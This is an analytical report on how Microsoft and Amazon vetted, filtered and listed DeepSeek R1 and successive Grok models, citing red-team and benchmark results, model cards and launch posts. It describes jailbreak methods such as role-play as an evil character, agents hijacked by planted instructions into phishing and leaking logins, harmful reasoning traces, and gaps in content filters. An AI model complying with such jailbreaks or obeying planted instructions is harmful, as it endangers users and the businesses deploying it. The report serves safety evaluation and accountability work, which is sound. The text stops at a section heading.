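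Microsoft described more extensive vetting in a March post about catalog security. It said that for models as prominent as R1, it went beyond its four file checks by having experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system before release.

That post was mainly about whether a bad model could compromise a customer's systems or Microsoft's own, so the experts may have spent most of their time looking for malicious code and security holes. Reading the source code wouldn't show whether R1 would explain how to make a toxin. The red teams could have found out by asking it, but Microsoft doesn't say whether they did.

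All three accounts state that Microsoft ran checks, but none gives the number of prompts, the attack success rate, the problems testers found or the result R1 needed to be listed. A customer couldn't tell whether R1 had done well, or whether it had done badly and Microsoft was relying on the filter. Microsoft turned the filter on by default but let customers opt out.

The second possibility seems more likely, because there was already public evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela had published its findings on the Monday, two days before Microsoft listed the model. Kela's researchers got R1 to help with ransomware and to give detailed instructions for making toxins and explosives. One of their methods was the "Evil Jailbreak", which tells a model to answer as an evil character with no safety rules. A competent red team would probably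 have tried something similar and got similar answers.

### Brad Smith's testimony and the retrained model

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different reason for confidence when Senator Jacky Rosen asked him about AI from adversarial countries before the US Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. Microsoft didn't let its employees use the app or offer it in its app store, because of concerns about data going to China and about Chinese propaganda.

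He said that because the model was open, Microsoft could "analyze it and change the code in the model" and remove "the harmful side effects". In *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use*, Digital Watch took this to mean that Microsoft had altered R1, and noted that he gave no technical details.

Hosting alone deals with the first concern, because a customer's prompts stay on Microsoft's servers even if the model is unmodified. It does not prevent propaganda or dangerous answers, because these come from the model's weights and would be the same on any server.

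Microsoft retrained R1 and listed the result as a separate model, MAI-DS-R1. According to its catalog card, Microsoft trained it further on about 110,000 safety examples and 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias. Microsoft also released the model's weights on Hugging Face.

One aim was to make the model discuss subjects that the original avoided, such as Chinese politics. Microsoft tested this with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. The original answered 31% of them and the retrained version 99%. The other aim was to reduce harmful answers, which Microsoft measured with 320 requests from HarmBench, the public safety benchmark that it also uses for its leaderboard. These are the attack success rates for the models' final answers:

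| Requests | Original R1 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 320 | 44.1% | 20.9% |
| Standard | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| With supporting text | 49.4% | 32.1% |
| For copyrighted text | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| About chemical or biological threats | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| About cybercrime | 51.9% | 38.5% |

The original model complied with about 141 of the 320 requests and the retrained version with about 67. That difference is far too large to be chance, but much of it comes from copyright requests rather than dangerous ones. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyright. If the same is true of these 320, the original complied with 60 of the 80 copyright requests and the retrained version with 21, which accounts for just over half of the improvement. On the other 240 requests, the compliance rate fell from about 34% to 19%.

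Microsoft also checked the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer. For chemical and biological threats, the original model's reasoning was harmful in 50% of cases, and its final answer was harmful in 36%. This means that in at least 14% of cases, the reasoning was harmful but the answer was not. A business that shows users the reasoning would expose them to that harmful material.

These results are hard to reconcile with Smith's phrase about removing harmful side effects. The retrained version still complied with a fifth of the requests, and according to its model card, R1's earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations".

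Customers who chose "DeepSeek R1" in the catalog most likely received the original model. Microsoft mentioned no changes when it announced the listing, and the MAI-DS-R1 card lists the two as separate models with different scores. Smith was probably thinking of MAI-DS-R1, since its two aims closely match the concerns he raised. But he didn't name it, and a senator could easily have believed that Microsoft had fixed the original R1. If he meant the model listed as "DeepSeek R1", Microsoft had changed it without saying so in the announcement.

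The card also contains a safety result for R1 published by Microsoft itself, although customers did not have it when the model was first listed. Microsoft was still offering the original R1 in May 2025, so if it had a maximum allowed attack success rate for this test without filters, that maximum was above 44%.

At the same hearing, Smith said that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that decided whether OpenAI's models were safe to deploy. He described no such procedure for DeepSeek, and Microsoft would have had difficulty setting up a joint board with a developer whose model it had simply downloaded.

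### What Amazon said

Amazon claimed much less than Microsoft. In its March announcement, it promised "enterprise-grade security", monitoring and full control over data. It also cited encryption and strict access controls. These are features of Bedrock and would protect a customer's data equally well with any model.

AWS also gave two scores for R1's abilities, 79.28% on a mathematics competition and 49.2% on a software engineering test. It gave no safety score and didn't say that Amazon had tested the model for harmful answers. Amazon may have run such tests privately, especially in the weeks before the serverless listing.

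Bedrock, unlike Azure, did not apply a content filter to R1 by default. AWS wrote that it would "highly recommend" adding Bedrock Guardrails, its content filter. It also "strongly recommends" using Bedrock's evaluation tools. This was sensible advice, but it left customers to decide whether R1 was safe enough and to set up the protection themselves.

Amazon was more open about its commercial reasons. In *Amazon is jumping on the DeepSeek wave* (Del Rey, 2025), AWS director Ankur Mehrotra said that no single model would meet every customer's needs and that "it's all about model choice." On this view, a cloud company needs a good reason to leave out a popular model, and customers decide whether the model's weaknesses matter to them.

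When Microsoft and Amazon listed R1, neither gave customers any evidence of how the model behaved, although Microsoft's claims sound more reassuring than Amazon's.

### How R1 did in independent tests

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon published results from testing R1 on 50 of HarmBench's 400 text requests, chosen at random. Their software searched for a wording that would get each request past the model's safeguards. They set R1's randomness to zero so that others could reproduce the results, and people helped check the answers.

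The software succeeded with all 50 requests. A sample this small can't establish that R1 would always fail, but the software's true success rate was probably at least 94%, because a rate of 94% would produce 50 straight successes only about 5% of the time.

Cisco's 100% and Microsoft's 44% are compatible, even though both tests used HarmBench. Cisco's software kept rewording requests to defeat the safeguards, whereas Microsoft appears to have sent them as written. The results suggest that R1 refused a little over half of harmful requests sent as written, and almost none when someone kept rewording them.

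Some other models' results were closer to R1's than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's o1 gave in to 26% of the requests, according to SecurityWeek, and the other models' rates ranged from 36% to 96%. Futurism identified the model at 96% as Meta's Llama 3.1. That is 48 of 50 requests, so its difference from R1 could easily be luck. Both catalogs already offered Meta's models. A rule strict enough to exclude R1 on this test would also have excluded Llama 3.1, which may be one reason neither company has announced such a rule.

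Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it had an interest in an alarming result. But its assessment cost less than $50, so either cloud company could have run a similar test before listing the model and published the result.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's safeguards were easy to remove, as were those of the versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku that customers could fine-tune. This weakness is little reason to single out R1, although the developer of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning, while DeepSeek can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

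The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran the largest official test eight months after the release. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

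CAISI also tested whether planted malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their work. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This is arguably a more serious finding than the jailbreaks for a business that wants to connect a model to its own systems.

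These figures are for R1-0528, a later version of R1. Since CAISI called it the most secure of the three, the original R1 that Microsoft and Amazon first listed presumably did no better.

The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also compared DeepSeek with some of the best-protected US models, and Llama 3.1's result in Cisco's test shows that not all US models were as resistant. But presentation choices can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

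According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally and didn't use the developers' own services. It therefore did not test the versions that Microsoft and Amazon were hosting. Cisco doesn't say who hosted its copy and mentions no content filter, so its result probably also describes the model alone.

An unchanged copy of R1 should behave much the same on any host, so the results are a good guide to what a Bedrock customer would get without guardrails. They are less informative about Azure's default service, where the filters would have blocked some requests. Microsoft's default filters don't cover cybercrime, so they may have blocked fewer of those requests, and R1 complied with more than half of the cybercrime requests in Microsoft's own test.

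### Later DeepSeek models and other Chinese developers

Both companies listed more DeepSeek models after R1. By May 2025 Microsoft was selling DeepSeek's models as Azure Direct models. AWS now offers several DeepSeek models as serverless Bedrock models. The 18 open-weight models it added in December 2025 included some from three other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

AWS still "highly recommends" guardrails to customers on its product page, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*, which gives no safety results. It also promotes the models' visible reasoning as a way for users to "understand, validate, and trust AI outputs". Microsoft's test of the original R1 suggests that customers should check the reasoning for harmful material before showing it to anyone.

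DeepSeek's models have since become more capable. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, with abilities similar to GPT-5's. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, so cloud customers are likely to want it for the same reason they wanted R1. CAISI reported only on capability and cost this time, so cloud companies have no official safety result to consult.

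*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) filled part of that gap in May. V4 Pro refused harmful requests when asked directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes.

This makes V4 Pro harder to vet than R1 in one respect. R1 failed a large share of plain HarmBench requests, so even a basic test would have raised concerns. V4 Pro could do well on the same test and still be vulnerable to an old jailbreak.

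## How Grok was listed after poor safety results

Microsoft and Amazon can offer Grok only if its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, supplies it, which is not the case with DeepSeek R1. They could therefore ask xAI for changes before listing a model, and a refusal would have kept Grok out of their catalogs. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, but both catalogs still list the models under xAI.

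### From Grok 3 to a private preview of Grok 4

Microsoft added Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini on 19 May 2025, the first day of its Build developer conference, and let customers try them free until early June. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) presented the listing as proof that the company didn't rely on a single model provider. Musk appeared in chief executive Satya Nadella's keynote, even though he had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

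Grok 4 went less smoothly. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on X, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI released Grok 4 days later, on 9 July.

The posts are weak evidence of how Grok 4 would behave on Microsoft's platform, where customers write their own instructions. But they alarmed Microsoft, which was preparing to list the new model, Tom Warren of The Verge reported on 7 August. His sources said that Microsoft had been red teaming Grok 4 throughout July, and one described some of the early reports as "very ugly" (Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*). Microsoft usually lists OpenAI's new models on the day of their release, but it was preparing a private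 preview of Grok 4 for a handful of customers.

Warren's sources were anonymous, and "very ugly" could describe almost any kind of failure. Microsoft declined to give him a comment from a named spokesperson. But his account fits what followed. *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*, from Tom's Hardware, also describes a private preview before the public listing, and Microsoft's card for the model reports poor safety results.

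Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers on 29 September, 82 days after its release, compared with nine days for R1. In the launch post, Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design". It didn't explain whether the two companies had retrained the model, put new safeguards around it or mainly tested it.

The delay may have been a response to the red team's findings, the bad publicity or both. The launch post lists three more of xAI's newer models that Microsoft already offered, including two versions of Grok 4 Fast, so the delay didn't apply to all of them.

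Grok 4 became generally available on 27 February 2026, which in Microsoft's terms made it ready for large-scale use in customers' products.

### Microsoft's findings on its model cards

Microsoft sells the Grok models as Azure Direct models. It has published an adverse finding for most of them, but the wording and conditions vary:

| Model | Microsoft's finding, compared with other Azure Direct models | Content filter and safety instructions | Safety prompt that customers can't turn off |
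|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both | Not on the card |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning | "Less safe" | Required | In the launch post, not on the card |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | "Less safe" | Required | Not on the card |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" | Required | Not on the card |
| Grok 4.6 | None on the August 2026 card | Not on the card | Not on the card |

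For Grok 4, Microsoft explained that "less aligned" meant a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It also warned that the model might be more likely than others to produce explicit content.

Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, the card for a version that answers without reasoning first, uses stronger language. Microsoft found higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content and of content that glorifies self-harm. It also reports "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. Customers must use both Microsoft's content filter and system safety messages (standing instructions about safe behaviour), but Microsoft says these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks", partly because the model may produce kinds of harm that the filter doesn't cover.

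On the same card, Microsoft recommends the model for real-time chat and customer support. The public writes the prompts in these applications, so vulnerability to jailbreaks matters more than it would in software that sorts a company's own invoices. The model's low price also makes it attractive to businesses with many users. At launch, it cost $0.20 per million input tokens, compared with $5.50 for Grok 4.

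The cards' text includes no figures for these findings. Microsoft refers customers to a benchmark tab and a chart in its portal, so readers can't tell from the text whether "significantly higher" means 15% against 10% or 60% against 10%. The Stanford results from November 2025 are at least consistent with the findings, since Grok 4 did worst on HarmBench of the five models compared earlier.

Microsoft's comparison with "other models" is also vague. It could mean that Grok 4 did worse than every other Azure Direct model, a category that already included DeepSeek's models in 2025. Grok 4 would then have done worse even than R1, which had done badly in Microsoft's own test. The finding is less serious if Microsoft meant most of the other models, or their average.

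### Text copied from card to card

Microsoft uses almost the same safety text for Grok 4.3 as for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning, with the model's name changed. Its reviewers may have reached the same conclusion about all three, but the repeated text doesn't tell a customer deciding whether to upgrade if the newer version is safer.

The copying is easier to see in Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* card, last updated in May 2026. The card advises customers to switch to "the reasoning variant" for deeper analysis and warns that the model may handle complex problems less well than that variant, even though this model is the reasoning variant. Someone evidently copied the text from the card for the non-reasoning version.

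On this card, Microsoft identifies the model in its adverse finding only as "Grok-4.1", so it is unclear which version the testers used. The finding is also oddly placed, under "Distribution" in a field called "More information". The "Safety evaluations" field has a more favourable summary, probably based on xAI's material, according to which safeguards "reduced attack success rates significantly". A customer who read only that field would miss Microsoft's warning.

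The August 2026 version of Microsoft's model card *grok-4.6* has no section on safety evaluations. Grok 4.6 may have done better than its predecessors, or Microsoft may not have finished its review when it wrote the card. Preview status doesn't explain the omission, because Grok 4.3's card included the finding while that model was still in preview. Customers who remember the earlier warnings could easily take their absence as a sign of improvement, but Microsoft has not claimed that the model improved.

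### Milder words in the launch posts

Many customers first hear of a model through its launch post. In *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, Moneypenny (2026) wrote that Grok 4.1 Fast "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". She presented this as a possibility, but on the card for the non-reasoning version, Microsoft reports as a test result that its evaluations "found" the model less safe.

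She also introduced the warning with "As with all frontier AI models", although Microsoft found that Grok differed from the other models it sells. The post does mention explicit and harmful content, and advises customers to use the filter and run their own tests.

The same post announced the general availability of Grok 4 but gave no safety results for it. In September, Microsoft had promised to "continue to harden the model and disclose new safety scores".

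Later posts leave out the findings. On 8 April, *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) described the model as a way to build reliable systems "within a governed environment" and didn't mention that Microsoft considered it less safe than its other direct models. That finding was on the card by May. Either Microsoft had the finding in April and left it out of the post, or it opened the public preview before finishing the evaluation.

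Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* relays Microsoft's assurance that its safety protections are on by default for the model. These include the content filter that, according to the model's card, probably won't address all the risks. When Microsoft announced Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it used xAI's benchmark results, which all measured capability, and suggested that customers run their own evaluations before deployment.

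Microsoft moved Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning and Grok 4.20 from public preview to general availability, even though their model cards still include the adverse safety findings. The preview stage could have been a chance to hold the models back.

### The safety prompt that customers can't turn off

The business that builds an application normally writes the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions. For Grok 4.1, Microsoft applies its own safety prompt. Customers can't disable it, and Microsoft tells them not to try to bypass or interfere with it.

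This is stricter than requiring customers to write their own safety instructions, which they can forget to do or do badly. A prompt is still a weaker safeguard than a separate filter, because a jailbreak may stop the model from following the prompt, while a filter can block an answer whatever the model does.

Microsoft hasn't published the wording of the prompt or a comparison of Grok's results with and without it. It also doesn't say whether the prompt was on when its testers found Grok 4.1 "less aligned". If it was, the finding describes the service customers use. Otherwise, that service may be somewhat safer than the card suggests.

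xAI's later results hint at how much a system prompt can do. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports an automated audit in which another AI system put the model into scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of the scenarios in which it acted as an agent. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32%. xAI calls this a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. The same obedience should make a fixed safety prompt more effective, but it would also make a malicious customer's instructions more effective if the two conflicted.

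Microsoft doesn't mention the fixed prompt on its cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.3. On the Grok 4.6 card, it rules out attempts to bypass "built-in safety mechanisms", which could mean a fixed prompt or the model's training.

### xAI's own results

xAI publishes far more numbers than Microsoft does, and most of them look much better. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model complied or the attack worked. The Grok 4.1 results come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and the Grok 4.20 results are for its ordinary mode, with one agent.

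| xAI's test | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a chat | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak from the user | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Malicious tasks for an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 4% | 30% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack an agent (AgentDojo) | 5% | 1% | 33% |

Grok 4.1 seems safer with jailbreaks than without them, probably because of how xAI measures jailbreaks. Its test checks for requests that the model "previously would have refused", so it may not count those the model already answered without a jailbreak.

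xAI's chat results could differ from Microsoft's for good reasons. xAI wrote its own test requests and jailbreaks, and it ran the Grok 4.1 tests with the system prompt from its own service, which differs from the one Microsoft's customers have. The two companies also may not have tested quite the same model, since Microsoft lists Grok 4.1 Fast and xAI's card covers Grok 4.1.

xAI had also made a mistake in its earlier cards. While testing Grok 4.1, it realised that it had previously used only the English prompts from a set in six languages. When Microsoft listed Grok 4, it directed customers to xAI's card for that model, and for nearly two months neither company told them about the error.

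xAI's audit is closer to Microsoft's view. Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the audit's chat scenarios, up from 19% for Grok 4. That is a long way from the 5% to 7% in the company's original card, and xAI published it in April 2026, after Microsoft had already warned customers about Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok 4.20 did better, at 14%. The scenarios put pressure on the model over a longer exchange, whereas each test in xAI's standard set is a single request.

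Hidden instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in a third of the AgentDojo tests of AI agents, up from 5% or less for Grok 4.1. The day after xAI published the figure, Microsoft promoted the model in its launch post for teams of agents that work in parallel. xAI gives no AgentHarm or AgentDojo result for that multi-agent mode.

xAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Microsoft's findings. Musk thanked Nadella when Microsoft listed Grok 4, as Shanthi M (2025), in *Elon Musk Thanks Satya Nadella As Microsoft Welcomes xAI’s Grok 4 Model*, reported. When Grok 4.6 arrived in the catalog, xAI encouraged organisations to use Microsoft's platform to evaluate it against other frontier models.

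### Amazon's listings

Amazon did not list any Grok models on Bedrock until more than a year after Microsoft listed Grok 3. In late May 2026, Business Insider's *Amazon Plans to Add SpaceX’s Grok Models, Boosting AI Offering* reported that Amazon and SpaceX were in talks and that SpaceX had already sent its models to AWS. An AWS spokesperson said the company was "always listening to customers about which models they want access to".

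According to the report, cloud companies were racing to offer the widest choice of leading models. Microsoft and Oracle already had Grok, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wanted Bedrock to become "the biggest inference engine in the world". SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain access to AWS's millions of customers.

A column in The Register, *AWS reportedly to tuck Grok into Bedrock, despite zero enterprise demand*, disputed that businesses wanted Grok. It argued that xAI was a risky supplier because all eleven of its cofounders had left and the company had changed owners and names within about a year. Microsoft had reported growing customer interest in Grok three months earlier, though it had a financial reason to say so.

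AWS added Grok 4.3 to Bedrock on 15 June. *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommends the model for customer support, case law research and questions about financial documents, and doesn't mention safety tests. By then, Microsoft had published adverse findings on several earlier versions of Grok.

xAI released Grok 4.6 soon afterwards, on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). AWS announced its Bedrock listing a week later in *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Microsoft listed the model on 26 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026). Two days later, AWS (2026) made it available in GovCloud, the part of its cloud for US government agencies and other customers with sensitive work.

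A week is short for red teaming, but AWS may have had longer with Grok 4.6, since SpaceX sent it models at least two weeks before the first Grok listing. AWS doesn't appear to have said publicly that it tested any Grok model for harmful behaviour.

*Grok 4.6*, AWS's model card for Bedrock customers, explains that the model costs $2.20 per million input tokens in most US configurations, lists which of about thirty regions can use it, and provides code for a first request. It includes no safety results. The "Usage Considerations and Limitations" section explains how to adjust the amount of reasoning and notes that the reasoning is encrypted, so customers can't read it to check how the model reached an answer, although AWS promotes visible reasoning as a reason to trust DeepSeek's models.

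AWS has since added Grok 4.7. The index page, AWS's *xAI*, still calls Grok 4.3 the developer's "latest model" directly below two newer ones.

Grok 4.3 allows the most direct comparison because both companies sell it. Microsoft states on its model card that Grok 4.3 is less safe than the alternatives, and it requires customers to accept two safeguards. In the Bedrock index, Amazon describes the model as having a "low hallucination rate" and being well suited to customer support. The model is presumably the same in both places, so the companies differ in what they choose to tell customers.

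### Whether Microsoft's review has a floor

Microsoft's review of Grok can appear to have worked. Its testers found problems, and the company delayed the public listing for nearly three months. It then published an unflattering judgement of a product it earns money from, which few sellers do. Customers could choose another model, add protection, or go ahead if their use was low-risk. If Microsoft had refused to list Grok, businesses could still have bought it from xAI, without Microsoft's filter.

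An admission rule needs a fixed level of risk that no listed model may exceed. Ranking last on safety does not prove that a model should be refused, because every catalog has a least safe model, and if Microsoft removed it, another would take its place.

The other reading is that Microsoft has no such level, or has set it too low to matter in practice. Microsoft has reported much the same weakness in one Grok version after another since September 2025 and has kept adding new versions. It acknowledges that the required safeguards probably leave some risk, but doesn't explain why that risk is acceptable.

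The safeguards also close less of the gap than they might seem to, because Microsoft's filter is on by default for its other direct models too. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 40% of the time against one model and 10% against another, and the filter stops three-quarters of the harmful answers from each. The rates fall to 10% and 2.5%, so the first model is still four times as likely to fail. Only a safeguard specific to Grok, such as the fixed prompt, could narrow that relative difference.

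Disclosure can replace a minimum safety score only if it reaches people. Microsoft left its findings out of the Grok 4.20 launch post and put one of them under "Distribution" on a model card. The people who use a customer's chatbot would be the ones reading any hateful or dangerous answers, but they will probably never see either document.

The best evidence that Microsoft has a minimum safety standard is its handling of Grok 4 in the summer of 2025. If the version it tested in July was too unsafe to list and the one it released in September was not, Microsoft applied some threshold, perhaps an informal one. But it may equally have been waiting for the headlines about Hitler to fade. On balance, its findings seem to have affected when it listed Grok 4 and on what terms it sold the later versions, but there is little sign that they could have kept any version out. Microsoft could show otherwise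 by publishing Grok 4's July and September results together, with the score that would have led it to refuse the model.

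## Filters, delays, refusals and removals

Listing Grok with a warning was only one of the choices open to Microsoft. A cloud company whose tests go badly can also require safeguards, limit who may use the model, wait, refuse to list it or withdraw it later. There are public examples of everything except refusal, though the cloud company didn't always make the decision:

| Response | Example | Who decided |
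|---|---|---|
| List with a warning | Several Grok models on Foundry | Microsoft |
| Require safeguards | The content filter and safety instructions for Grok 4.3 | Microsoft |
| Limit access | Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in both catalogs | Mainly Anthropic |
| Delay | Grok 4, held to a private preview first | Microsoft |
| Refuse | No well-documented case | |
| Remove | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government and Anthropic |

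Amazon has no clear example of its own. It took 49 days to offer DeepSeek R1 as a serverless model, but it hasn't said safety was the reason.

### How the two content filters work

Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, uses classifiers, models trained to categorize content, to check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate each as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filter blocks text rated medium or above and images rated low or above by default. A fight scene in a novel would probably pass, because Microsoft rates mild fictional content low.

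According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the customer's software gets an error if the prompt is over the limit, and the filter withholds the answer if the answer is over the limit. If an application displays the answer while the model is still writing it, the filter stops the text only when it detects a problem, so a user may already have read the beginning.

Other classifiers check for jailbreak attempts, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and copyrighted text. The violence category includes weapons, but none of the four main categories covers cybercrime, so a politely worded request for ransomware could get through.

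If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes ahead without it, and Microsoft adds an error message to the result. Software that doesn't check for this message will show the unfiltered answer as usual. This may be reasonable for a shop that wants its help desk to stay available. It is harder to defend for Grok 4.3, because Microsoft considers the model unsafe enough to make the filter compulsory.

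Customers can adjust the severity limits, but Microsoft describes the settings backwards in its current guide. It calls "Low" the least restrictive, although it flags everything of low severity and above, and "High" the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content. A cautious customer could easily choose "High" and get the weakest protection available other than none.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails also screens prompts and answers, but customers have to set it up. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* lists options including topics to avoid, thresholds for harmful content, and personal details to remove. For example, a bank could set its chatbot to avoid discussing which shares to buy. A filter built this way should suit the application better than a general one.

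Of the two companies, only AWS gives a headline figure for its filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says Guardrails helps block "up to 88%" of harmful content in formats such as text and images. That figure is a best case, and AWS doesn't say in the announcement how much harmless content the filter blocks by mistake.

R1 complied with 44% of harmful requests in Microsoft's test. In the best case, a filter would catch 88% of those answers and cut the rate to about 5%, but an attacker who kept trying would probably still get through.

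### Which models the filters cover

A customer's default protection depends on the route the model took into the catalog:

| Route | Default filter | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Direct model | On, except for audio models | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| Serverless deployment in Foundry's older portal | On for most language and image models | Yes, for each endpoint |
| Managed compute on Foundry (early 2025) | None built in | The customer decides whether to add one |
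| Serverless Bedrock model | None until the customer sets up a guardrail | Yes |
| Bedrock Marketplace model or customer's import | None until the customer sets up a guardrail | Yes |

Microsoft seems to have tightened its rules on turning off the filter. Customers could opt out when Microsoft listed R1, but they now have to apply for permission to turn it off for an Azure Direct model. In the older portal, customers can also lose the filter by accident, because it is off by default when they connect to a serverless model through any interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, and they have to add filtering themselves.

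Microsoft is inconsistent about whether the filter applies to partner and community models. In its current guide, it says the filter applies to models sold by Azure, which would leave out Claude. Elsewhere, it says default safety settings apply to all Foundry models except audio ones.

The biggest filtering gap is in managed compute, the usual route for Hugging Face models, which make up most of the catalog. In February 2025, Microsoft told customers on this route, in *Model catalog and collections in Azure AI Foundry portal*, to connect the filter themselves and pay for it separately. Microsoft may have changed this since.

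Some models on Bedrock don't work with Guardrails. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of TwelveLabs' Pegasus, a video model that supports guardrails in version 1.2 but not in version 1.5. A request that includes a guardrail fails if the model doesn't support it, but the same request works without the guardrail, so a developer in a hurry might remove it. The safer fix is to use AWS's separate ApplyGuardrail function, which screens any text the customer sends it, whichever model wrote it.

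Since April 2026, a central security team in a large organisation has been able to apply guardrails to every Bedrock model that the organisation's accounts use, which makes them harder to forget. The customer still has to turn them on. A small business that never opens its safety settings gets a filter with Grok 4.3 on Foundry but not on Bedrock.

AWS says it "might" also run automated checks for abuse. If AWS staff report a problem, they expect the customer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours and investigate, partly by examining the customer's own logs. Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may have little to examine.

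### Who limits access to the most capable models

Anthropic's most powerful models reached both catalogs in 2026 with limits on who could use them. Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, became available on Bedrock on 7 April to an initial list of approved organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presents this cautious release as a joint decision by Anthropic and AWS. Microsoft tells Foundry customers that access is "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion".

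Microsoft's version fits the other evidence better. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 partners and then, in consultation with US security agencies, to about 40 more companies. Amazon and Microsoft were themselves among the first 12, though AWS did at least help run the programme on Bedrock, where its account teams contacted the approved customers.

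Anthropic followed with two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with Anthropic's own classifiers, which block risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. On Bedrock, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it. AWS's model card, *Claude Mythos 5*, says access is limited because the subjects the model covers are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge can help defenders and attackers.

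A developer can also change a catalog's usual terms. Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of all Fable 5 prompts and responses, with human review, so that it can spot misuse. Bedrock customers must agree to this before using the model, and AWS warns them that their data will leave AWS's security boundary. Amazon had promoted full control over data as a reason to run R1 on Bedrock.

The cloud companies also set their own limits, but probably not for safety. AWS opened Fable 5 to accounts gradually, depending partly on how much they used Bedrock, which suggests a shortage of computing capacity. Microsoft gave pay-as-you-go customers a default allowance of zero tokens per minute for Fable 5, compared with 40,000 for Opus 4.8. Its list of allowances appears to date from June, so the zero may also reflect the model's suspension that month.

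Amazon now seems to have more say over access. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* tells developers that Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model. Fable 5.1 is open to all Bedrock customers, while Mythos 5.1 requires verification. For Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, customers have to look up the criteria in their AWS account. The criteria can't depend only on how dangerous a model is, because Fable 5.1 is open and Haiku 5.5 may not be. It is unclear whether AWS or Anthropic verifies the Mythos customers.

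### How Fable 5 was withdrawn

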